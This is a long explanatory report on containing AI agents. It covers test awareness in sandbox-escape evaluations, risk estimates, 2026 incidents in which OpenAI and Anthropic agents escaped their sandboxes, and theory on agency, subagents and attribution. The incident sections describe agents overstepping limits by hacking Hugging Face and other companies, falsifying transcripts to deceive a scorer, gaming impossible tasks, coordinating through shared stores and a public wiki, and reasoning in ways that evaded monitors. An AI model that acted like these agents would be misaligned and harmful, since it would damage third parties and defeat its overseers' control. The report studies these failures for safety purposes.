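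If an effect of that size applied to sandbox escapes, tests could seriously understate the risk. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 34% of situations it believes are real and 7% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognised half of the tests, it would misbehave in (34% + 7%)/2, or about 20%, of them, and researchers would underestimate its real rate of misbehaviour by two fifths.

Some evidence suggests that tests can also overstate how badly agents behave in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. O'Rahilly says other experiments suggest that Claude behaves more responsibly when it believes a scenario is real. One possible explanation is that an agent is less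 careful with a password it assumes is fake.

A model's beliefs about what a test measures may matter more than whether it recognises the test. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the evaluation's correct objective shifted their results substantially in one direction, and telling them a wrong objective shifted the results in the other. An agent that thinks Siren measures problem-solving might treat the hole in the sandbox as part of the puzzle, while one that thinks it measures obedience would stay inside. peralice told Fable 5.2 both that it was in a benchmark and what the benchmark measured, so the two experiments may not conflict.

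For now, nobody can correct Siren's figures by moving them up or down, but its comparisons are probably more reliable than its absolute rates. When one model reaches outside the sandbox much less often after its developer states the rules, awareness of the test is less likely to explain the difference because it is present in both conditions. However, the rules themselves could reveal what the test is for, so this comparison is not entirely reliable either.

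### The developer as tester

Anthropic trained the models that Siren tests, wrote the scenarios, ran them and published the results. It also sells the models, so it has an incentive to design tests that they pass. Siren still reports some unflattering figures, including misaligned use in a quarter of scenarios for Mythos 5.

Training may also come to resemble the test, as it did when Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near copies of the blackmail tests. If Anthropic's added boundary training resembles Siren, the newest models' low rates may be partly due to practice on similar tasks. The separate evaluation with 1,800 scenarios also showed a large improvement, which is some evidence of a broader change.

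An outside organisation can keep its tests secret from developers. AISI published SandboxEscapeBench but kept some tasks private, so that a developer cannot train a model on all of them, even by accident. AISI also tests what models are inclined to do. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe its tests of whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company, and whether they could tell a test from real use.

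Outside testers still depend on what developers show them. Souly and colleagues had access to the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not to that of GPT-5. Usually only the developer has detailed records of real use, which Hsu and Arnesen needed to find that OpenAI's tests were too pessimistic. It would probably be best for outsiders to choose the scenarios and for the developer to provide the model, its reasoning and a comparable sample of real work.

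### Estimating the risk

Anthropic's division of risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do leaves open how to estimate the likelihood. For an agent acting without an attacker, a rough estimate is:

P(harmful escape) = *w* × *t* × *a* × *m*

Here *w* is the chance that the sandbox has a usable weakness, and *t* is the chance that an agent in such a sandbox tries to leave. If it tries, *a* is the chance that it succeeds, and if it succeeds, *m* is the chance that it does something harmful outside. SandboxEscapeBench provides evidence about *a*, and Siren about *t* and *m*. Neither measures *w*, which depends on how well a particular company maintains its sandboxes.

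Suppose *w* is 5%, *t* is 25%, *a* is 80% and *m* is 5%. Multiplying them gives 0.05%, or 50 harmful escapes in 100,000 tasks. If clear rules reduced *t* to 2%, the expected number would fall to four. If better maintenance instead reduced *w* to 0.5%, it would fall to five. Doing both would reduce it to 0.4. The two measures help about equally in this example, and a company that relied on only one would miss most of the benefit of the other.

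The two differ in an important way that the average doesn't show. If the company uses the same sandbox for all 100,000 tasks, a weakness is present in all of them or in none. With the original figures, there is then a 95% chance of no harmful escapes and a 5% chance of about 1,000. A company could go months without an incident and wrongly conclude that its agents were not inclined to leave.

Simple counts of past incidents can mislead for a similar reason. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found only four serious cases in about 481 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a test with internet access.

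The factors also affect one another. An agent has to notice a hole before it can try to use it, so a more capable model might try to leave more often even if its values had not changed. A company therefore can't safely combine *t* from an old model with *a* from a new one. It also can't safely apply *a* from Siren's sandboxes, which have easy exits, to a well-maintained sandbox.

A low result on either test can also become outdated quickly. Opus 4.5 never solved the hardest tasks in SandboxEscapeBench, but within five months Anthropic had a model that could. Propensity can change even faster, because a new instruction is enough to change it. If an attacker takes control of an agent and orders it to escape and steal data, *t* and *m* both approach 1. With the original figures, the chance of a harmful escape in that task would rise from 0.05% to about 4%. Good behaviour in Siren would then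 offer little protection, and the company would have to rely on the strength of the sandbox and limits on the damage the agent could do outside it.

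## The containment failures of 2026

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier to do this, but a mistake had left Anthropic's connected to the internet. Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack, so they had switched off the safeguards that block hacking in their products, which left containment as the main protection.

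### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent worked in its own container. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, the containers had no direct internet access. Agents had to fetch any software packages they needed from an internal store.

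OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all used the same store with the same login. In Lampson's terms, the store was a storage channel, because one agent could leave a file there and another could read it.

Agents began using this channel during training. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which required online documents the agent could not open. The agent tried to get out through the store and failed, but left a file behind. On 12 May another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

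OpenAI's staff had four chances to notice that something was wrong:

| Date | What staff or their monitoring noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May (approximately) | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
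| 5 July | The store had crashed, and agents had taken administrator control of it | Staff took the store offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw they had found |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems | Staff stopped the ExploitGym tests and began a wider investigation |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" these warnings. Its dates for May and June agree with OpenAI's. Axios leaves out 5 July, which does not fit that description because staff acted that day, though not thoroughly enough. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

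The failure seems to have been partly one of communication. According to OpenAI's report, responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the board and of how significant the agents' messages were. Both statements can be true only if the responders' discovery never reached those leaders, a problem that a better sandbox would not have fixed.

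OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were on the internet again, and they then exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw in the store. Some then targeted Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 10 and 13 July, they combined flaws in its systems with login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also misused an account at one outside service and a customer's application at another. On 19 July, agents took control of machines in OpenAI's own research systems, where Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets.

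Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data were safe. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July. This was nine days after they had first run code on Hugging Face's servers and 55 days after agents had first used the store to reach the internet.

### What the agents wanted

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

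OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were a small minority. But of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the board's research would be useful to others and because they tended to help their peers. The agents on the board were not a random sample, since most had found it while looking for a way to cheat.

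Most of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They were wary of submitting these answers because they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them, though as far as the investigators know, it made no such check. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked another company mainly to find out how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's report, the agents were looking for solutions online, but this explanation fits less well because many of them already had the answers.

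The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, dates that OpenAI set, and nearly all the transcripts came from the final week. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. Outsiders have therefore studied what the agents did, but not why staff did not act on the warnings.

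The evidence also had problems. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to do much of the reading. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents being studied had falsified small passages, apparently to deceive the scorer rather than people. OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

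OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues also admit that they made some drafting choices partly because they worried companies might stop inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their findings.

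### OpenAI's repairs and the second escape

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, removed the store from the research environment and required virtual machines in place of ordinary containers. It also stopped all use of the experimental model behind most of the attack. In late July it paused training for two weeks, partly because of the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that it also paused because an unreleased model called Astra, which had no part in the attack, had reached the level of hacking ability at which OpenAI's policy required a pause.

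OpenAI then extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

An escape on 20 September showed that OpenAI had become much faster at detecting escapes but still could not reliably stop them. An agent working on a search task, which should have had no internet access, managed to send queries to a public chatbot. This was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing its improvements in August (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the agent ran for another two and a half hours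 because an automatic shutdown failed (Forkast, *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet*, 2026; TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) links the pause to reports about agents' behaviour on government websites. In its incident report, which Kahn quotes, OpenAI links the pause to the gap in network restrictions exposed by the September escape, and says it would resume training only after confirming the repair and testing the system further.

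By then OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other incidents from before the July shutdown. Kahn reports that some of them affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and that in others agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

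California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The warnings of May and June support the claim that OpenAI could have foreseen an escape. It is less clear that OpenAI could have foreseen an attack on another company. Agents had already used strangers' exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI does not say that its staff knew this at the time.

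### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI announced the attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents within a day. A fourth emerged in August from transcripts that the first search had missed.

All four happened in exercises, built by an outside partner called Irregular, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic intended the exercises to have no internet access and told the models they had none, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the connection was open. The instructions also failed to say which systems were off limits.

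| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's live database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
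| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually decided that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. The earliest of the others happened in April. Each run included 10 to 34 hours of active work, so anyone monitoring it would have had plenty of time to step in. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

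In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It had told the models that they had no internet access and then asked them to attack something, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise. The company was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped after identifying the systems as real.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic admits that these tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. By then it had paused its hacking tests and restarted them with a live monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside partners must now confirm before every test that the environment is sealed. They must also check that the task is solvable, because an agent given an impossible task tends to look for another way.

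### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In September, Anthropic published the results of a much larger search. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which a Claude model then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

The company also withdrew part of its July explanation, in which it had inferred what the models believed from what they wrote. It now thought that their reasoning was biased towards continuing. It also found that the models were reckless, meaning they were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Its evidence was strongest for Mythos 5.

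Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each command result from the incident separately, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had explicitly done so for only 1%. It could evidently recognise the real internet but rarely did so while pursuing its goal.

The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with small changes. At the point just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated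 way to do the same thing.

Instructions had a strong but short-lived effect. The model stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier.

These experiments also weakened the more hopeful part of the July account. The internal research model had stopped during the real incident but continued in most replays, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

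Anthropic next built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5, which also had the highest rate of misaligned use in Siren, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. They acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm a real company. It could also reflect the same bias, because Mythos 5 had earlier said its surroundings were simulated when they were real.

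Anthropic found no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. It has agreed to let METR investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### Whether better sandboxes are the answer

A simple lesson engineers could draw from Anthropic's incidents is to configure the sandbox properly. Anthropic still believes that none of the four would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and this is hard to dispute. Someone could have found the open connection in minutes by trying to load a web page. The company also reviewed recent tests in its own sandboxes and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden resources.

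OpenAI's report supports a more pessimistic view, that capable agents will find whatever error remains. It warns that agents may discover and abuse a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment, and that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". OpenAI's experience that summer is the best evidence for this. Its staff blocked one flaw in early July, and within days agents had exploited another. Two months later, after a much larger effort, an agent found a third way out. Anthropic's search also supports this view, since models had used several mistakes in its sandboxes, though without compromising anything outside.

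The more agents a company runs, the more likely it is that at least one will find a given flaw. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it and the company runs 20,000 agents independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. OpenAI's agents could also tell one another what they had found, so hundreds of them could use a single discovery. Keeping agents apart is therefore a security limit in its own right, and OpenAI had neglected it by giving them all the same store.

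Better sandboxes still help. In the Trail of Bits tests, a minimal virtual machine held where an ordinary one failed. Each of OpenAI's escapes went through a supporting service that the sandbox allowed agents to reach. In early July, staff repaired the store and kept it in use, but after the attack they removed it. Removing a service is safer than repairing it because removal also eliminates flaws that nobody has found yet. It is less convenient, though, because developers have to put every package an agent might need into the sandbox in advance.

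Removing services can't be the whole answer, because some work needs a connection. OpenAI and Anthropic now both want several independent barriers, along with monitoring and better alignment. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a simple measure, adding the instructions and software it uses in its products, made models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside an ExploitGym task. Anthropic's replays suggest that this effect might fade during a 30-hour run.

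Training also needs attention because it can undermine containment. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions, and that this behaviour increased during training of the model behind most of the attack.

Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents, but a separate monitor that examines models' reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour. This suggests that a model's biased reasoning can mislead its overseers as well.

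### Why the incidents do not give a failure rate

Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs that ended in attacks on real systems. To calculate the rate of such attacks, those seven should be divided by the number of runs in which the internet connection was open and the model had some reason to use it, rather than by all 481 million transcripts, most of which showed no sign of internet access. The rate would be one in ten if there were 70 such runs, and one in a thousand if there were 7,000.

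OpenAI's numbers are also hard to interpret. The 700 attackers, out of tens of thousands of agents, used the same exit and recruited one another, so they are closer to one escape than to 700 when estimating how often a sandbox fails. Counting them separately would give a misleading failure rate of a few per cent.

An AI-generated summary accompanying The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as calling the attack one of "80 known incidents". There is no total from which to calculate a failure rate, and the count includes only incidents that somebody found. Anthropic's first search missed one of four incidents, and OpenAI's agents were active on the internet for weeks before the company understood what they were doing, so quieter escapes may still be undiscovered.

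The unusual conditions make it even harder to generalise. The models had reduced safeguards, were told to hack, and often faced tasks they could not complete honestly. An agent repairing a billing program has much less reason to attack anyone. But ordinary companies have fewer security specialists than OpenAI, and their agents work with real customers' data.

A case report also cannot establish which cause mattered most. OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. All three were present at once, so the history of the attack does not show whether removing one would have prevented it. Anthropic's replays are more informative because they change one thing at a time, although they start from transcripts in which the model had already gone wrong.

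Successful containment is rarely reported. One exception is METR (2026), which announced after an initial scan that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its own evaluations. Like Anthropic's finding about its own sandboxes, this is mildly reassuring, but it would be much stronger evidence if METR had also reported how many agents tried to escape and failed.

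## Identifying who is acting in an environment

Premise 5 is that overseers can tell what a contained system is and which actions are its own. OpenAI's slowness to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack bears on this premise. Overseers need to know where the system ends and have records that link each action to whoever performed it. The system also needs to tell other parties apart, because an agent that mistakes one party for another can do harm while trying to follow its instructions.

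### An experiment that reveals agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. Its example of something that is not an agent is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water very well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the definition with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it chooses left, the probability is 30%. The test then goes roughly as follows:

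1. Researchers move the cheese, so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse time to learn this. The mouse starts to choose left.
2. They put the cheese back and make the ice worse, so that the mouse usually slides to the side it did not choose. Again it learns to choose left.
3. They disconnect the mouse's position from its chance of getting cheese, and change the ice once more. The mouse has no reason to respond, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

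The mouse's choice is a decision because it adapts, and cheese is the goal because the mouse responds to the cheese for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such experiments correctly identify decisions and goals.

A thermostat by itself fails the test for agency. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

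Whether a chess program counts as an agent depends on how it works. Suppose the rules change so that the player who is in checkmate wins. A program that plays from a trained network would keep trying to checkmate its opponent, and would lose. Retraining it would produce a different player, so the training process is an agent but the finished network is not. A program that searches through future positions could adapt without retraining, and so count as an agent, as long as someone updated the rules it uses in the search.

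A company usually passes this test. If it sells 100 − *bP* items at a price of *P* and has no costs, its revenue is highest when *P* = 50/*b*. If customers become twice as sensitive to price, so that *b* rises from 1 to 2, a company that knows this will cut its price from 50 to 25.

The agent that repairs the billing program would probably also pass, because it can read about a change even though its parameters are fixed. If it read that the test command now deletes customers' invoices, it would have a reason to stop running the tests. The same ability makes agents hard to contain, because an agent that learns of a barrier may look for a way around it.

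The test is less helpful for counting agents. It merges agents that share a goal, so a person and a robot that want exactly the same thing are counted as one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake to correct in later work. They also analyse a learning system in which one part chooses actions and another predicts the rewards. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, while a coarser model contains one.

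### Judging from behaviour alone

Investigators often cannot repeat an incident under different conditions, and have only a record of what happened. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, give a way to estimate from such a record whether a system is an agent. They compare descriptions of the system as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, with descriptions of it as an agent, which pursues a goal. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, then:

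P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

*G* is the probability that the goal-based descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, and *D* is the same probability for the rule-based descriptions. In one version, each extra bit in a description's length halves its weight. If the only goal that fits the observed behaviour takes 20 bits to describe, and the only rule that fits it equally well takes 30, the goal has 2¹⁰ times the weight of the rule. The probability that the system is an agent is then about 99.9%.

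A falling stone counts as a device because the laws of motion predict its path directly, while describing it as wanting to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating if the room is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near this temperature". A network that plays the board game Go looks much more like an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is short, while a mechanical description would be an enormous list of numbers.

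This conflicts with the first test, under which a trained network with fixed parameters is generally not an agent. Kenton and colleagues object that the behavioural method considers only what a system actually does, so it might count the rock in the pipe as an agent. But both methods are useful, because a description in terms of goals helps an overseer predict a system's next move, and the mouse experiment shows whether the system would adapt to a new barrier.

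### Where an agent ends

Orseau and colleagues assume that the observer already knows which system to watch and what its inputs and outputs are. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain why this is a large assumption. They compare a person playing a video game, who sees the game only on a screen and acts on it only through a controller, with an agent that is part of the world it acts on. An agent of this kind has no well-defined inputs and outputs. It is made of the same kinds of parts as its surroundings, which may even contain copies of it.

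Some theoretical guarantees about an agent may not apply when its environment contains another agent like it. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. No computer can run AIXI itself, so an environment containing a second AIXI is not among those the first considers, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out. Proofs that assume the agent considers the true environment then no longer apply.

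In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether something is an agent depends on choices the observer makes. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to reach it. They argue that each of these also depends on the observer's choices. For example, an observer could include the stick within the boundary of a person who uses it to feel the way, or leave it out. An observer could also treat a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having the goal of doing so.

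*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, not an objective feature of a system. The objection doesn't seem fatal, because speed also depends on a choice of reference frame, and police can still measure it once everyone agrees to use the road as the reference.

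Engineers can choose where to draw the boundary of an AI system. The billing agent could be the language model alone, the model with its harness, or both plus the notes and programs that the agent has written. Its developer doesn't need to know which of these is the real agent. She can run them all in one virtual machine, define the system as whatever runs there, and limit the machine's connections. The lack of a natural boundary is therefore a serious problem for a theory of agents but a smaller one for containment, provided that the limits apply to an environment rather than to a particular agent.

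### When an agent builds another

The subagent problem, which Armstrong sets out in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, shows how limits on a particular agent can fail. A robot in a world of square tiles earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. To stop it from gaining too much power, its designers penalize it based on how quickly it *could* reach a red button, compared with how quickly it could have reached the button if it had taken no action.

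Suppose the ability to reach the red button in *n* moves counts as 0.9ⁿ. The robot starts eight moves away, so its ability is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The shortest route to the blue button passes beside the red one, where the robot's ability would be 0.9. The penalty for this increase would be about 0.47, even if the robot had no intention of pressing the red button. To avoid the penalty, it has to take a long detour.

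The robot could instead build a second robot from nearby parts and program it to go straight to the blue button. The second robot passes beside the red button, but the first is still eight moves from that button and cannot give the second any orders. The first robot's own ability is still 0.43, so it incurs no penalty and collects the reward sooner.

Counting the second robot's ability as well may not help, because that robot may be so simple that it can only go straight ahead. Armstrong compares it to a boulder that rolls past the red button, since it makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn. The designers would need a definition, set in advance, that covers every possible subagent and excludes ordinary objects, and the tests for agents do not provide one.

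The trick works only if the first robot gives up some control, because if it could order the second robot to the red button, that power would count as its own. The second robot also can't press the red button without causing a penalty in this set-up. Some other penalties, such as one for losing power, are harder to avoid. More generally, *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that a penalty on the state of the world applies whoever changes it, so building a subagent makes no difference.

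In a sandbox, a harness rule that rejects the billing agent's own requests to edit the folder of tests would not stop a program the agent wrote from editing it. Making the folder read-only would stop both, because the operating system applies that limit to everything in the sandbox. Limits that a program passes on to everything it starts therefore solve much of the subagent problem, but only inside the sandbox. They do not cover a job the agent starts on another company's server, or another agent it persuades to help.

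Stopping an agent raises the same difficulty. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a safety interlock that shuts down an agent when it becomes too powerful. The interlock does not automatically stop any subagent the agent has already started. The agent would have built the subagent to improve its own score, so it is unlikely to have given the subagent an interlock. According to the paper, the general problem of stopping every possible subagent is unsolved.

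*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) gives an example in which an agent that runs a car factory can add a second assembly line. The agent can build a line that stops when it sends a signal, or one that keeps building petrol cars regardless. With one agent design, the agent was indifferent to building the unstoppable line. A more careful design avoided building it, but gave the agent a weak incentive to lobby. An overseer who can switch off the whole factory does not have to rely on either design. Similarly, switching off a virtual machine stops every program inside it, including any the overseer did not know about.

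Agents may also create subagents by accident. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a search through a rich enough set of possible solutions may find one that runs its own search, with a goal slightly different from the original. Since people can't register an agent they don't know exists, this is another reason to prefer limits that apply to everything in a sandbox.

### Why a server cannot tell who sent a request

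Suppose a payment service receives a thousand refund requests, all with a developer's password. The requests may have come from the developer, her coding agent, a program the agent wrote earlier, or a thief who found the password online. The service can record the time, network address, password and contents of each request, but these might all be the same whichever of them sent it. A request can also include the name of the software that sent it, but any program can give a false name.

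This is the problem that made Anthropic check Claude Cowork's requests inside the virtual machine instead of on its servers.

Agents that use other people's credentials can make a server's records misleading. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that agents searched the web for exposed access keys and used them to collect data from a crime-statistics site run by the FBI. The data were public, and the agents only got around restrictions on automated access, but anyone who relied on the keys to identify the visitors would have blamed the people who had left those keys exposed.

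### What credentials can prove

The simplest remedy is to give each agent its own account. The payment service could then distinguish the developer's refunds from her agent's, and the developer could let the agent view payments but not refund them.

A session token gives an agent temporary access for one piece of work. In Cowork, the user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine, which receives a token with narrower permissions. Anthropic can revoke this token without revoking the user's access, so an overseer who notices something wrong can stop the agent at once, without first establishing whether the user is to blame.

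Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed identifiers for particular instances of AI systems, such as one chat session, rather than for a model that millions of people use. Others could use the identifier to look up information about that instance, such as whom to contact if it causes harm. Without a signature or similar protection, though, one agent could copy another's identifier.

In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed authenticated delegation, which adds proof of who sent the agent. It builds on the systems that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. One credential identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has authorised the agent to do. The payment service could check all three before making a refund.

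Websites that have no account for the agent can identify it by digital signature. The agent's operator signs each request with a secret key and publishes a matching key that lets anyone check the signature but not forge one. According to Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's agent publishes such keys under a scheme called Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare also lists the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. A valid signature therefore links a request to OpenAI's service but does not identify the customer behind it.

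| Remedy | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The sender had that agent's credential | Whether someone else had stolen or borrowed it |
| Session token | The sender had access granted for one session | Whether the user, the agent or a planted instruction caused the request |
| Agent identifier | Which instance the request names, if nobody can forge the identifier | Whether the information about it is true, and what unregistered agents do |
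| Authenticated delegation | A particular user gave a particular agent certain permissions | Whether the user wanted this particular action |
| Signed web request | The sender had the operator's secret key | Which customer was in control, and who sent unsigned requests |

None of these identification methods would have prevented the theft in Anthropic's phishing exercise. A real employee started the agent and gave it the harmful instructions, so every credential would have been valid. Attribution would have helped afterwards by leading investigators to the employee and then to the phishing email.

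The remedies also work best for agents that cooperate. An agent can avoid identification by leaving out its identifier or using somebody else's password. Containment helps because a proxy outside the sandbox can add the identifier to all traffic that passes through it, even if the agent does not cooperate. But if the agent finds another way out, its traffic will carry no identifier, so overseers will be least able to recognise its actions after an escape, when they most need to. Websites could refuse all unsigned requests, but this would also shut out most human visitors.

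Companies have not settled on a common system. In May 2026, Anthropic called for common identity standards and referred other developers to a project on agent identity and authorisation at NIST, the US standards agency. Anthropic also suggested that an agent might eventually have a blend of its own identity and its user's. The record of the refunds could then name both the developer and her agent, which would be more useful than naming only one.

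Records also have to follow a task from one agent to the next. Anthropic warns that a main agent may trust a subagent's report too much because it comes from inside the system, even if the subagent took the contents from a stranger's web page. A signature from the subagent would prove only who passed the information on. To judge whether to rely on the information, the main agent would also need to know where the subagent got it.

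### Tracing agents from outside

In September 2026, outside researchers showed how far attribution is possible without such records. Sydney Von Arx of the non-profit Nightingale and the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found agents using an old German wiki for programmers as a message board. They told Reuters that they found them in late August, while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents.

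According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, the wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers identified nearly 17,000 by agents. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents used 3,700 different names, all of which they had chosen themselves. The names therefore did not prove how many agents there were or who ran them. Some messages were about how to impersonate the site's moderators.

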